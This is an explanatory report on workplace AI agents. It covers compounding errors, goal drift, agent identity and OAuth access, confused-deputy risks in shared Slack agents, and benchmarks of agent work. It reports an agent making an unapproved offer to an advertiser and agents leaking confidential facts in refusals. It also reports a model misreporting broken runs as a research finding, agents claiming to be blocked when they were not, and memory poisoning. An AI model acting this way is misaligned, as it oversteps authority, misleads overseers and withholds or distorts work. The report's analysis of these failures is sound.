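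Missing context can harm an agent's work without any sign of an error. Hema Thanki, a product marketer at Anthropic, asked Claude to turn a Slack thread of more than 15 messages into a document for customers. The first draft took about two minutes. Thanki then noticed that Claude had worked from a shortened version of the thread, which had skewed the document's framing, and pasted in the fuller context. The document took four versions and about 45 minutes. Todorova fairly presents this as a success, but it depended on a person who knew what the thread was about.

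### Choosing a model for each step

*Model routing* saves money by giving routine steps to cheaper models, but the models in each role can change quickly. In October Dotson described Argon as a flagship model for long jobs, and by December Google's agent was using it for routine steps. A customer's agent can therefore switch to a different model for the hard steps without the customer doing anything.

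The savings can be large. If 90 out of 100 equal-sized steps go to a model that costs a tenth as much, the job costs 19 percent of what it would cost on the expensive model alone. But the router has to estimate how hard a step is before it is done. Reading a customer's email may look routine, yet one sentence in the email can change the task. Suppose the cheap model gets 99 percent of its steps right and the expensive one 99.9 percent. If no errors are repaired, the chance of a flawless job falls from about 90 percent with the expensive model alone to about 40 percent with both. Real routers should do better than this because they send the cheap model the easier steps, but failed jobs can still offset the savings.

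### How errors add up

If each step succeeds independently with probability *p*, the chance of finishing *n* steps is *pⁿ*, so an agent that is 99 percent reliable at each step has a 37 percent chance of finishing a hundred. The formula assumes that the agent never repairs an error.

If the agent catches and repairs a share *c* of its errors, the chance that a step leaves an unrepaired error is (1 − *p*)(1 − *c*). With *p* at 0.99 and *c* at 0.9, this comes to 0.01 × 0.1, or one step in a thousand. The chance of finishing the hundred steps correctly then rises from 37 to 90 percent, as it would if the agent made a tenth as many errors and repaired none.

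Agents can easily catch some coding errors because failing code usually produces an error message. The agents in Google's *Build a Daily Tech Digest Agent with Managed Agents* read these messages and fix the bugs. Omissions are harder to catch because they produce no message. Steph Soderborg, who works in product operations at Anthropic, asked Claude to find every product problem that enterprise customers had reported in the previous week. Claude read Slack channels for about 50 minutes and condensed roughly 120 findings into 23 open issues and 14 resolved ones. When Soderborg asked it to check its work, it found 15 more.

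If all 15 were genuine, the first report contained at most 37 of 52 issues, or 71 percent. It was still valuable, since Soderborg estimates the job would have taken her at least a week. But nothing in the first version indicated that so much was missing, and Claude looked again only because she asked. The standing instructions should probably include a second pass for any report that people will rely on.

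Errors also tend to come in groups. If 100 jobs of 100 steps each contain 100 errors in total, the errors will spoil about 63 jobs if they fall at random, but at most ten if they come in clusters of ten. The simple formula therefore underestimates how many jobs finish cleanly. But a cluster often has a single cause, such as a misread instruction, which the same model may repeat on another attempt. Asking that model to check the result may not help much either.

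In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) gave models the plan and all the knowledge needed for a long task, so the models only had to carry it out. Accuracy per step still fell as the task went on, and models made more mistakes when the text they were reading contained their own earlier mistakes. Larger models had the same weakness, but models that reasoned before answering largely avoided it. For other models, restarting from a clean record may work better than continuing from one full of mistakes.

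### What goes wrong in long runs

*Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) tested whether models could run a simple business for a long time. Each agent managed a simulated vending machine by ordering stock, setting prices and paying a daily fee. Each task was easy on its own, but a run could use more than 20 million tokens. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o3-mini made a profit in most of their runs, but every model had runs that failed. Agents forgot orders, misread delivery schedules or got stuck in irrelevant loops, from which they rarely recovered.

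The breakdowns had no clear connection with when the context window filled up, so a larger window would probably not have prevented them. These models date from early 2025 or before, and the agents on sale in December 2026 are much stronger. The study is therefore a better guide to the kinds of failure that occur than to how often they occur.

*Goal drift* is a gradual move away from the original aim. An agent looking for the cause of a bug might start tidying nearby code and never return to the bug. In *Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents*, Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025) gave agents a goal and then put them in situations that favoured competing aims. The best agent, based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, kept to its goal almost perfectly for more than 100,000 tokens in the hardest setting, but all the models drifted to some extent. Repeating the goal at intervals is an easy precaution,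 provided compaction hasn't altered its wording.

Agents can also stop too soon. Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrapped up tasks early as it approached the limit of its context window, so the company's engineers made the harness reset the context. Claude Opus 4.5 didn't have the problem, so the resets became useless. When a firm changes the model inside its agent, some safeguards will probably become unnecessary and some new problems will probably appear.

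Stale memory is harder to notice, because an outdated note looks the same as a current one. If the customer with the late invoice has hired a new bookkeeper, an agent with the old address will keep writing to someone who has left. Anthropic lets administrators view, edit and delete what Claude Tag has stored, but someone has to find and remove the outdated notes. An attacker may also plant false notes in the agent's memory.

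Duplicated work can come from a crash, or from agents that don't know about one another. *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025) lists repeated steps among 14 kinds of failure in multi-agent systems. Overlap does little harm if someone notices it. When Soderborg asked Claude which customers had requested a certain feature, another internal assistant had already posted a partial list, and Claude merged the two and removed the duplicates. If both assistants had been writing to the customers, some would have received two messages.

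In a basic loop, the model rereads the accumulated text at every step, so long jobs cost more per step than short ones. If each step adds 1,000 tokens, doubling a job from 100 steps to 200 roughly quadruples the total the model reads, from about 5 million tokens to about 20 million. Compaction reduces this processing, as does caching, which lets the developer reuse earlier processing and charge less for it. Google also meters the computing behind sessions and stored memory, according to Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes*.

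An agent that gets stuck in a loop overnight can run up a large bill before anyone checks on it. Anthropic lets administrators cap Claude Tag's token spending for the whole organisation and for individual channels. A cap stops useful jobs as well as pointless ones, so someone still has to check what the agent was doing when it reached the limit.

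## How an agent gets access to company systems

An agent that chases unpaid invoices has to read somebody's mailbox and the firm's accounting records. The firm can arrange this in two ways. Under *delegated access*, the agent works through an employee's account, with some or all of that employee's permissions. Under *agent identity*, the firm gives the agent its own account and credentials, much as it would for a new employee. The choice affects which records the agent can reach and whose name appears on its work.

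### Borrowing an employee's access

Most office services handle delegated access with a standard called OAuth, which lets a person give another program access to their account without sharing their password. For example, Maria, who keeps the books at the design studio, could use OAuth to connect an agent to her email.

1. The agent's app sends Maria to the email provider's own login page. She signs in there, so the agent's developer never receives her password.
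2. The provider shows her which permissions the app wants, such as reading messages or sending them. Each permission is a *scope*.
3. If she agrees, the provider issues a *token*, a string of characters that the app presents with every later request. The token works only for the scopes she approved and usually expires soon, but the app can often renew it without asking her again. This lets a persistent agent work overnight.
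4. When the agent sends a payment reminder, the provider checks the token and sends the message from Maria's address.

The provider can record which app used the token, so an administrator may be able to tell which messages the agent sent and which Maria typed, but the customer sees only an email from Maria.

A company may require employees to link their Slack or Teams accounts to ChatGPT before they use the assistant there, according to OpenAI's *Using @ChatGPT in Slack and Microsoft Teams*. The employee opens a link, signs in, completes the connection and repeats the request in the original thread.

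Delegated access can't give the agent more access than Maria has. ChatGPT's Slack connector, for example, reaches only conversations that its user can open, according to OpenAI's *Using Slack in ChatGPT*. The firm's administrators can narrow this further by restricting which roles may use a connector and which actions it may take. But ChatGPT's settings don't change what the connected service itself allows, according to OpenAI's *Managing app permissions in ChatGPT*. Limits set in the service are safer because they still hold if something goes wrong inside ChatGPT.

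Scopes are coarse, though. A scope that lets an agent email a payment reminder also lets it email a signed contract. *Google Workspace AI Agent Permissions and Audit Trail* (Ganglani, 2026) recommends the smallest possible Gmail and Drive scopes, with human approval for risky actions. It also distinguishes per-user access from *domain-wide delegation*, in which an administrator lets one program act as any employee without asking each of them. This saves a large firm time, but a thief who stole that program's credential could get into everyone's mailbox, not only Maria's.

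VentureBeat reports that Google's personal minis use delegated access through short-lived tokens and can't send anything outside the firm without explicit approval. Google began offering them in private preview on 9 December.

A personal dot also works from its owner's accounts, so it can leave out other people who need to know. *Who OpenAI's always-on agents work for* (Reynar, 2026) gives the example of a dot that warns an office manager about an early subscription renewal but not the colleague who holds the budget. Reynar's company sells a product meant to fix this problem. The obvious remedy is an agent that reads everyone's mail, but many employees would object to that more than to a personal dot.

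### An account of its own

Anthropic's *Agent identity in Claude Tag* (2026) gives two reasons why borrowing a person's access doesn't work for a shared agent. When several people steer one task, no single person's permissions are always the right ones. The agent may also be working on a schedule it set itself, long after the person who asked has logged off. Staff turnover causes problems too, because when an employee leaves and the firm closes their account, any job that depended on it stops.

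An agent with its own identity appears in office software much as a colleague does. Google's team minis get an email address, a calendar and Drive files, according to Wheatley (2026) in *Google unleashes Gemini agent to transform the way people get work done*. They can't access private emails, chats or files until somebody grants them access. Gangwar adds that every mini has a visible agent badge and a designated human owner, and that Google planned to release team minis in the weeks after 9 December. OpenAI's specialist dots, which were still in pilots in October, follow the same approach. Microsoft's Entra Agent ID gives agents entries in the company directory.

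Anthropic documents this arrangement in most detail for Claude Tag, which is in public beta. Claude Tag starts with no access of its own to the firm's external systems. An administrator attaches connectors, code repositories and instructions to a Slack channel, often as a named *bundle*. The connectors use *service accounts*, which are accounts for software rather than people. Anthropic describes the path of a channel member's request for last week's sign-ups as follows.

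1. Claude starts work in a sandbox for that thread. The sandbox contains none of the credentials the administrator provided.
2. Claude's request for the data goes to Agent Proxy, a checkpoint between the sandbox and outside systems. The proxy blocks any destination that the firm's settings don't allow.
3. The proxy adds the credential as the request leaves. The model never has the key, so it can't reveal it in a reply.
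4. The database answers the service account, and Claude posts the result in the thread.

Some systems can accept a signed token instead of a stored key. Anthropic issues a token that lasts ten minutes and identifies the organisation, the agent and the destination. The receiving system can verify which organisation's agent is calling, but those details don't identify the employee who made the request. Anthropic's log does, so an investigator would need both that log and the receiving system's record.

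Direct messages in the same Slack product work differently. If Maria has connected her Claude account and writes to Claude privately, it uses her connectors and permissions, and most of its actions appear under her name. Pull requests (proposed code changes) are an exception, because GitHub shows the Claude app as their author even when Claude used Maria's access.

| Agent | Whose permissions it uses | Whose name is on the work |
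|---|---|---|
| Personal mini | The employee's | The employee's, with an agent badge |
| Personal dot | Those of its owner's connected accounts | Usually the owner's |
| Claude Tag in a direct message | The user's | The user's, except on pull requests |
| Team mini | Those the firm grants it | The mini's |
| Specialist dot | Those the employer grants it | The dot's |
| Claude Tag in a channel | Those an administrator gives the channel | Claude's service accounts |

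The last row may be oversimplified. Tenable, a security company, reports that for Google Drive and similar connectors, a Claude Tag bundle uses the login of the administrator who connected the service. Drive's log would then show the administrator's name, and the channel could reach the administrator's files. Anthropic promised in June that a shared channel "can never become a side door into someone's private documents". By Tenable's account, that holds only if the administrator connects a separate Google account created for Claude.

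### Connectors, protocols and the screen

Developers used to write a separate connector for every pairing of agent and application. Five agents and a hundred applications would need 500 connectors. With a shared standard, each agent and each application needs only one adapter, or 105 in all. Anthropic published one such standard, the *Model Context Protocol* (MCP), in November 2024.

Under MCP, an application's owner runs a server that gives the agent a list of tools, each with a description and the information it requires. The model chooses a tool, the agent's software sends the request in the standard format, and the server returns the result. Anthropic's rivals also use MCP. In April 2026 Google announced managed MCP servers across its cloud services, according to The Next Web's *Google just launched its agentic enterprise play* (2026). SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that Gemini-based agents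 could also use tools on companies' private servers.

An MCP server identifies who is behind a request mainly by the credential attached to it. An employee's token identifies the employee and usually the app, while a service account's credential identifies the agent. Neither shows whether the employee asked for the action or the agent initiated it.

An *agent-to-agent protocol* connects one agent to another. Under Google's Agent2Agent, an agent publishes a card that describes what it can do and how callers must identify themselves. Another agent sends it a task, answers any follow-up questions and collects the result. The receiving agent can check the caller's credential, but that doesn't prove that a particular employee approved the task. The caller doesn't see which records the other agent read to produce the result.

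Many business systems have neither kind of link, especially the websites where small suppliers take orders. An agent can still use these sites through a browser, as Operator did. Keverenge (2026) notes in *OpenAI's answer to Meta Muse is a cute AI agent* that each dot has its own browser. Ortiz reports that since 2 December, dots have been able to sign in to websites with credentials from a password manager.

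The website receives a correct username and password, along with technical details such as the network address. Unless the agent identifies itself or the site detects automation, the log will look as if Maria had signed in. Whether a site may lawfully block such agents is a separate dispute.

Passwords also lack scopes, so an agent that signs in as Maria can do anything Maria can do on the site unless the agent's own software limits it. Administrators can restrict which internet destinations code in Claude's cloud environment can reach, according to Anthropic's *Set up and manage the new unified Claude experience*. A list of permitted domains can block the code from a supplier's website entirely, but it can't allow the code to check an order while preventing it from cancelling one.

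### One order across two firms

Suppose a café chain has ordered 5,000 paper cups and needs more for a festival. Its purchasing manager, Priya, tells the chain's procurement agent to raise the order to 8,000 and get the cups by Friday. The procurement agent and the supplier's sales agent each have their own account and mailbox. The supplier's customer portal has no connector, so the procurement agent signs in with Priya's stored password.

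The table assumes that both firms keep good logs.

| Step | Whose permission applies | Café chain's log | Supplier's log | What neither firm can see |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Priya gives the instruction | Priya's authority to buy, within the agent's procurement role | Her request and the agent's plan | Nothing | How the other side will interpret "by Friday" |
| The procurement agent emails the sales agent | The procurement agent's, for its own mailbox | A message sent from the agent's account | A message from the café chain's address | The instructions the other firm gave its agent |
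| The sales agent checks stock and agrees to Friday | The sales agent's, for stock records and its mailbox | A reply received | Records read and a reply sent | That the supplier means dispatch and Priya means delivery |
| The procurement agent signs in to the portal | Priya's, for her portal account | A browser session run by the agent | A login by Priya | Both ends of the session in one record |
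| The procurement agent changes the order | Priya's, for changing orders | The agent's clicks and typing | Priya changed 5,000 to 8,000 | The whole path from her request to the new order |

The agent acts under its own identity until the fourth step, when it starts acting under Priya's. If it then enters 80,000 cups by mistake while she is at lunch, the supplier's records will show that she ordered them. The café chain's log shows that the agent placed the order, but the supplier can't see that log and may not accept a copy from a customer who wants to cancel.

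The misunderstanding about Friday is harder to catch because no entry in either log is false. The supplier's agent promised Friday, and the cups left the warehouse on Friday, but they hadn't arrived when the festival opened. Two employees might have made the same mistake over the phone, though one of them might also have mentioned the festival.

The supplier can't easily tell from an email what the agent is authorized to do. The supplier's mail system can check that the message came from the café chain's domain, but not that the agent may spend money. Colleagues in Workspace can see Google's agent badge, but a recipient at another firm may see only an address.

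The supplier could create a portal account for the procurement agent, with permission to change quantities up to 10,000 but not delivery addresses. An order for 80,000 would then fail, and the log would show the agent's name. If the portal also required a purchase reference on every change, the two firms could match their records. But the supplier would have to do this work for each customer, mostly for the benefit of customers who have agents. Stored passwords require no extra work from the supplier, so they will probably remain common.

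### Least privilege and the confused deputy

The portal account with a 10,000-cup limit is an example of *least privilege*, giving an account only the access its job requires. Anthropic's setup guide tells administrators to request a service account that is read-only or covers a single project, and says that Claude "can never exceed what the key allows". This protection doesn't depend on the model's judgement, so an agent with a read-only key can't delete a customer record even if it badly misunderstands its instructions.

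Restricting an agent's access makes it less useful, because it can combine information from fewer systems. In its June post, Anthropic reports that its own teams that get the most out of Claude grant generous access from the start and reduce it later. In the same post, it advises firms to begin with a few channels, read the audit trail and add access one grant at a time. Anthropic charges for channel work by usage, so it gains from generous initial access. Starting with limited access is better for anything confidential, since removing a permission doesn't make people forget what the agent has already shown them.

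Curity's *AI Agent Access Control* objects that a channel's access stays in place until somebody changes it. Curity, which sells identity software, wants the firm's systems to check each request against the agent, the user and the circumstances, and to end access when the task ends. Ten-minute tokens don't answer this objection. They limit how long a thief can use a stolen token, but the next person who asks Claude for the same data will trigger a new valid one.

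The danger here is the *confused deputy*, a program that misuses its authority on behalf of someone who lacks it. The programmer Norm Hardy described the problem in 1988 with the example of a compiler, a program that translates code, which had permission to write to a folder containing billing records. A user without that permission told the compiler to save output under the billing file's name, and it overwrote the records.

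A shared agent can also give people data they don't have access to themselves. Oasis Security's *Claude Tag* describes a private channel for the launch of a billing feature, where an administrator has connected Claude to the data warehouse. A marketer who has never had access to the warehouse joins the channel, asks Claude how many enterprise accounts signed up last week, and gets the number.

Anthropic's post openly explains that a channel member who can't open a code repository can ask Claude to read it, if the channel's profile permits. Anthropic calls this access model unusual but thinks shared agents need it. Claude is a textbook confused deputy if the administrator connected the warehouse for the engineers and never thought about who might join later, but not if the administrator meant everyone in the launch channel to have sign-up figures. The channel's permissions are identical in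 both cases, so Claude Tag can't use them to tell the two apart. Oasis Security points out that the real decision about access has moved from the firm's identity team to whoever adds people to the channel.

### Keeping colleagues' data apart

Any agent with several users, whether it comes from Anthropic or another developer, needs a rule about which user's access applies. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agents App in Slack* explains that teams can also put an OpenAI workspace agent in a Slack channel.

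Claude Tag normally uses the data that a channel's profile allows, even if the person asking can't open that data themselves. Anthropic plans an additional check that would limit Claude to data the person asking can also open, which would stop the marketer's request. But Claude posts its answer where the whole channel can read it, so the marketer would still see the sign-up figures if an engineer asked for them.

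To close that gap, the agent would have to use only data that every reader is allowed to see. Administrators can do this by hand by limiting each channel's access to what its least-privileged member can see, as Anthropic suggests. They then have to revise the limit whenever somebody joins, which is easy to forget in a channel with 38 people.

Anthropic disables Claude Tag by default in any Slack channel with a guest, such as a contractor. An administrator can instead choose a "Channel only" setting, which removes the connectors, instructions and memory Claude inherits from the wider workspace. If a guest joins partway through a conversation, the conversation restarts with this reduced access when a workspace member next posts in the thread. Whichever setting applies, Claude won't search the workspace from a channel with guests. However, guests can still use any connector that an administrator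 attached directly to the channel, including one that has been forgotten.

Anthropic doesn't reduce access this way for the firm's own staff. If it did, a channel with one very junior member would become almost useless.

An agent's memory can carry information between colleagues even when nobody makes a suspicious request. What Claude learns in a private channel stays in that channel, but it shares memory across public ones. Evoke Security's *Claude Tag* gives the example of a lunch order that becomes available in a channel about pets. This isn't strictly a leak, because every employee could already open the lunch channel. But people write freely in public channels that they think nobody reads, and an agent may bring up a remark about a client's finances that no colleague would have searched for. By default, Claude can also search public channels it hasn't joined, though administrators can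 limit it to the channels it is in.

Personal data needs a different safeguard. If Maria asks in a channel for something that only her own connectors can reach, Claude asks her permission before using them, and it can hold the result for her to review before posting. Requests from other people in the thread run on the channel's access. Anthropic has designed Claude to treat their posts as information for Maria's task and not as instructions, but unlike the limits on a read-only key, this relies on the model making the distinction correctly each time.

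Administrators can limit Claude to certain roles, but this can also leave gaps because the limit covers only messages that people send themselves. Claude can still reply when a bot or an automated workflow tags it, so an employee without permission to use Claude might get an answer by triggering such a workflow. Both the workflow and Claude would then be acting as confused deputies.

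## What the agents can finish and how firms use them

The Remote Labor Index is a collection of real freelance projects. In October 2025 the best AI agent could finish 2.5 percent of them well enough for a paying client to accept the result, and by November 2026 the best agent could finish 41.3 percent. The projects are mostly design, video and 3D work, so a firm that wants an agent to chase late invoices needs other evidence too.

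### Freelance projects

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) collected 240 projects that freelancers on the website Upwork had completed. An AI agent gets the original brief and files, and human evaluators compare its work with the freelancer's. The agent passes if a reasonable client would accept its work as at least as good. Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* reports that three evaluators vote on each project, with 94.4 percent agreement. The median project took the freelancer 11.5 hours and was worth $200.

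Scores rose slowly at first. The best agent still scored about 4 percent in February 2026, but Claude Fable 5 reached 15.8 percent by July, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. Claude Fable 5.2 achieved the 41.3 percent score, more than double the 17.9 percent that Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* lists for the previous version, Fable 5.1. The same document lists OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at 20.8 percent.

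Better models explain only part of the rise up to July, because the agents' working conditions also improved. Together, *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) and Scale Labs report that agents in the original tests could spend at most $30 on a project and had one hour to finish it. By July, agents had up to 24 hours and more than 30 professional programs, and Fable 5 had a budget of $150. A second agent also criticised each deliverable, and the first revised it until the critic accepted it or the money ran out. A firm that gives its agent less time and no critic should expect a lower success rate.

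The index leaves out any project that involves talking to the client. Brand and Burnham add that its makers chose work that evaluators could judge by eye or ear, which is why so much of it is multimedia. Much of what people want from dots or Duet, such as answering a customer or correcting an order, would not have qualified for the index.

METR, an independent evaluator, measures progress by task length instead. It records how long people need for a set of tasks, mostly in software, and estimates the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. *CoworkerBench* (Barres, Mekala and colleagues, 2026) reports that agents can now sustain tasks that would take a professional more than a dozen hours. But the Center for AI Safety found that on the Remote Labor Index, the time a project had taken people didn't predict whether agents would succeed at it. Agents took minutes to finish some coding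 and digital art that would take a person hours, but they failed at transcribing music, which a skilled musician does quickly. A manager therefore can't assume that an agent that handles long coding tasks can also do a short job in another department.

### Professional tasks

GDPval, OpenAI's test, is closer to office work. Its 1,320 tasks, such as preparing a price quote for a medical-equipment customer, come from 44 occupations and take a professional about seven hours on average. Experts compare the model's work with a professional's. Brand and Burnham report that by February 2026 GPT-5.2 Pro had matched or beaten the professional on 74 percent of tasks.

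Artificial Analysis, a testing company, runs a version that ranks models against one another. Claude Opus 5 scored 1861 on it in summer 2026, more than 100 points ahead of Fable 5, according to *Claude Opus 5 is a workhorse*. On the usual scale for such ratings, a 100-point lead means winning about 64 percent of head-to-head comparisons. The scores don't measure how often either model matches a professional.

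GDPval gives the model everything it needs except what it can look up on the web. APEX-Agents, from the company Mercor, hides the relevant files among irrelevant ones. Its 480 tasks come from investment banking, consulting and corporate law, and a model grades the answers against a list of required facts. The best score in February was 30 percent. That figure is probably well out of date, because in June Fable 5 scored 65.5 percent on Mercor's separate coding test, 20 points ahead of Opus 4.8 (Mercor, *Claude Fable 5 tops APEX-SWE with a 20-point lead*, 2026).

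Even the messy files in APEX-Agents are tidier than a real company's. Hua and Lian point out in *WorkWorlds* (2026) that all the tasks in a project draw on the same pool of material. In a real firm, the accountant and the sales manager may have access to different records, and last month's price list may no longer apply.

In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) object to GDPval for another reason. They think choosing occupations by their share of the economy was a mistake because AI's effects are so uneven. Their test has 206 tasks in fields where they expect the strongest models to matter most, such as chip design, finance and law. GPT-6.2 Astra came first in November. The test is a sensible way to follow the best models, but it won't do much to help a firm choose an agent for purchase orders.

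Researchers at Epoch AI, an institute that studies AI progress, tested six models on 11 tasks from their own jobs, ranging from designing graphics to drafting short articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). The top scorers, Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65 percent of the requirements that Epoch would apply to an employee.

In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) count that as a failure, because Epoch would have rejected or revised every piece of that work. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set a limit so low that 22 percent of runs couldn't return an answer, then presented the missing answers as a finding about the models. An editor who saw only the final write-up could easily have believed that finding.

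Epoch had dropped one task, making basic charts, because Fable 5.1 usually got it right the first time, and Epoch's staff now partly automate that step. Removing tasks as models master them lowers the average, so the 65 percent slightly understates how much help Epoch gets. In November, Hong (2026) repeated the exercise with newer models in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, and still none met the standard.

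For an agent that has to update a customer database, tests of how well it operates software may be more relevant. Anthropic's comparison puts Gemini 4 Carbon first on AutomationBench, a test of business workflows, with 53.9 percent. Fable 5.2 scored 51.4 percent, up from 31.4 percent for Fable 5.1. OSWorld 2.0 tests the use of ordinary computer programs. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra, the model behind dots at launch, scored 72.6 percent on it and took roughly 40 minutes per task. Its predecessor took about 75 minutes and scored lower. At 40 minutes per task, the agent is probably better suited to overnight work than to tasks an employee is waiting on.

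### Whole workdays

Most of these tests give an agent one well-defined job. Barres and colleagues instead gave agents a simulated workday in one of 60 occupations, with language models playing 482 coworkers across 100 tasks. The work itself is easy, but it is hard to know whose approval the agent needs and what it may tell a customer.

GPT-6.2 Astra, at its highest effort setting, did best, passing 68.2 percent of workdays on a single try. Over three tries, it passed 84.0 percent at least once but only 50.0 percent all three times.

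If the agent had had an independent 68 percent chance of passing on every try, it would have passed about 32 percent of tasks all three times and about 97 percent at least once. The actual figures are closer together because some tasks were reliably easy for it and others nearly impossible. A firm can therefore use a few trial runs to identify many of the jobs an agent can do, although this agent passed 34 percent of tasks on some tries and failed them on others.

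In one of those tasks, the agent acted as the programming director at a television station, where a network broadcast had displaced an advertiser's show. In two of its three attempts, it offered the advertiser a new slot before the sales manager had approved it. In one of those attempts, it later tried to withdraw the offer, but the advertiser had already read it.

Agents passed 92.8 percent of the checks that tested technical work but only 69.7 percent of those that depended on other people. They passed 61.3 percent of the checks on discretion and fairness. A typical mistake was to refuse to share confidential information but reveal it in the refusal. Using more computing power to let the models reason for longer cut their failures to act, such as leaving a report unfinished, by 30 percent. It cut their failures to hold back, such as making an unauthorised promise, by only 10 percent.

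These workdays are probably harder than average, because the researchers kept only tasks that at least one of four models had failed. But the simulated colleagues may be more patient than real ones.

A persistent agent also has to find work that nobody has assigned to it. In *AutoBuddy*, Chen, Madrigal Diaz and colleagues (2026) tested this at Microsoft with 120 tasks hidden in a simulated company's mail, chats, calendars and records. Their software compares the records before and after each attempt, so an agent can't earn credit just by claiming to have done the work.

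Seventeen models scored between 0.23 and 0.70 out of 1, with Claude Opus 5.5 at the top. Weak models overlooked tasks, while strong ones found nearly all of them and made their mistakes later. GPT-6.1 Sol, which OpenAI added to ChatGPT Work in September, found 99 percent of the tasks but ranked seventh. In 41 percent of its attempts, it stopped to ask a question or reported that it was blocked. Many managers would prefer a question to a wrong change in the accounts, so its score may be a little too low. But in some of these cases it already had what it needed, and Opus 5.5 did the same tasks without asking.

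Grok 4.7 made the opposite mistake, treating 88 percent of the finished requests on its lists as still open. The scoring didn't penalise this redundant work, so Grok came fourth. In the design studio, the customer with the late invoice might have received a second answer to a question an employee had settled the week before.

How much work an agent finishes can depend heavily on its model. EconoTimes' *ORGWorld Benchmark Finds AI Agents Struggle in Simulated Workdays* (2026) reports that Fable 5.2 completed 69.6 percent of simulated nine-hour days and Gemini 4 Carbon 55.4 percent, while 13 of the 18 models completed fewer than 20 percent.

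| Test | Work | What the score means | Best score | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remote Labor Index | Freelance projects, mostly multimedia | Projects a client would accept | 41.3% (November 2026) | Anthropic |
| GDPval | Tasks from 44 occupations | Work at least as good as a professional's | 74% (February 2026) | Brand and Burnham |
| APEX-Agents | Banking, consulting and law | Tasks that passed a model's check | 30% (February 2026) | Brand and Burnham |
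| Epoch's office tasks | Research, writing and graphics | Share of an employee's requirements met | 65% (October 2026) | Hong and colleagues |
| CoworkerBench | Workdays among colleagues | Tasks passed on all three tries | 50.0% (November 2026) | Barres and colleagues |
| AutoBuddy-Bench | Tasks the agent must find itself | Average credit per task | 0.70 out of 1 (November 2026) | Chen and colleagues |
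| ORGWorld | Nine-hour workdays | Days completed | 69.6% (December 2026) | EconoTimes |

### Why a pass rate doesn't measure usefulness

An agent with a low pass rate can still save a firm a lot of time if the jobs are long and the results are quick to check. Suppose a job takes a person *t* hours, the agent succeeds with probability *p*, and somebody reviews each result and redoes the failures from scratch. On average, the firm spends the review time plus (1 − *p*) × *t* on each job, so it saves time only if the review takes less than *p* × *t*.

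The median project in the Remote Labor Index takes a person 11.5 hours. If an agent succeeds on 2.5 percent of such projects, using it saves time only if each review takes less than about 17 minutes on average. At a 41.3 percent success rate, the limit rises to about four and three-quarter hours, which is ample for reviewing most floor plans. For an email that takes five minutes to write, the limit is only four and a half minutes even at a 90 percent success rate, and the reviewer may need that long to find out what the customer asked.

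This calculation assumes that the reviewer catches every failure, but failures can be hard to spot. One Remote Labor Index project called for a redesigned bathroom, with a 3D model and realistic pictures. GPT-5.5 produced an attractive picture with an image generator, but its 3D model was crude and misshapen. A client who looked only at the picture would have approved the work.

Using another model to review an agent's work can make the results look better than they are. The Center for AI Safety built an automated judge and tuned it to match human verdicts on older agents. The judge then accepted 17.9 percent of GPT-5.5's projects, while people accepted 6.25 percent. Barres and colleagues asked five models whether an agent had handled its workday well, without giving them the list of checks. Four objected to fewer than half of the failed workdays. On the television task, some of the models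 described the unauthorised offer and approved of it.

Missing context affects both the agent and the reviewer. An agent can write a good payment reminder to a customer who shouldn't receive one, because the owner promised the customer another month over lunch and none of the files mention it. Brand and Burnham note that GDPval, APEX-Agents and the Remote Labor Index all give the agent a single set of instructions and then grade the result, whereas office workers ask questions and get corrections along the way. The tests are therefore stricter than real work in one respect, because an employee could fix a poor first draft after a single comment, but easier in another, because the instructions are complete.

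Correcting an agent's mistakes can take more time than the agent saves. Suppose an agent sends 100 payment reminders without review and saves five minutes on each, or 500 minutes in all. If three of them go to customers who have already paid, and each takes three hours of apologies and corrections, the firm loses 540 minutes. It ends up 40 minutes behind, even though the agent succeeded 97 percent of the time.

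### What firms and testers have found

Some of the best controlled evidence from workplaces concerns older tools that helped people without replacing any of their steps. In a 2025 study, the economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond followed 5,172 customer-support staff as their company introduced an AI assistant in stages. The assistant suggested replies, and the staff decided what to send. With the assistant, they resolved 15 percent more problems per hour on average.

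METR found the opposite among experienced programmers. In early 2025 it gave 16 of them 246 real tasks in software projects they knew well and decided at random whether they could use AI on each. They took 19 percent longer with AI, but afterwards believed it had made them about 20 percent faster. Today's agents are far better, so the slowdown is weak evidence about them. The programmers' mistaken impression is still a good reason for firms to measure time saved instead of asking employees to estimate it.

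CoworkerBench includes a newer experiment, though in a simulated company. Professionals did some of the same workdays as the agents, either alone or with an AI assistant. Working alone, they met 39.6 percent of the checks, and the assistant raised that by about 20 percentage points. They were new to the company and the clock ran eight times faster than normal, conditions that give a tool that reads quickly an unusual advantage. The average agent easily beat these participants on technical checks but did about as well as they did on discretion.

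Company accounts are more useful for learning how people use agents than for measuring how much they gain. Anthropic's *Agents you can coach* (2026) describes the software company Asana, where employees talk through ideas, meeting recordings and Slack conversations with Claude, then enter the results as tasks with named owners. Agents with roles such as campaign analyst or content writer pick up tasks from there. Anthropic published this as an account of good practice by a customer, so it is favourable. But the routine fits Epoch's finding that models do better when somebody has defined the task clearly.

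Independent testers tend to find that the agents produce excellent first drafts but are less reliable at finishing work. Every, a media company that reviews AI products, tested GPT-6 Astra in September. According to *Astra is worth the fuss. We’re still keeping Fable*, the model produced writing, consulting work and designs that the reviewers wanted to keep, and Dan Shipper praised the way it operated software. Fable 5.1 still did better on complicated apps, and Astra kept adding text and buttons that nobody had requested. An extra button on a draft web page is easy to delete, but an agent with the same habit and access to customer records might add something much harder to notice.

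Barres and colleagues also ran a commercial agent, Cognition's Devin, on their workdays. With Claude Opus 5.5 as its model, it passed 35.0 percent on a single try. Devin is mainly a software engineering agent, so it may have been at a disadvantage in a television station.

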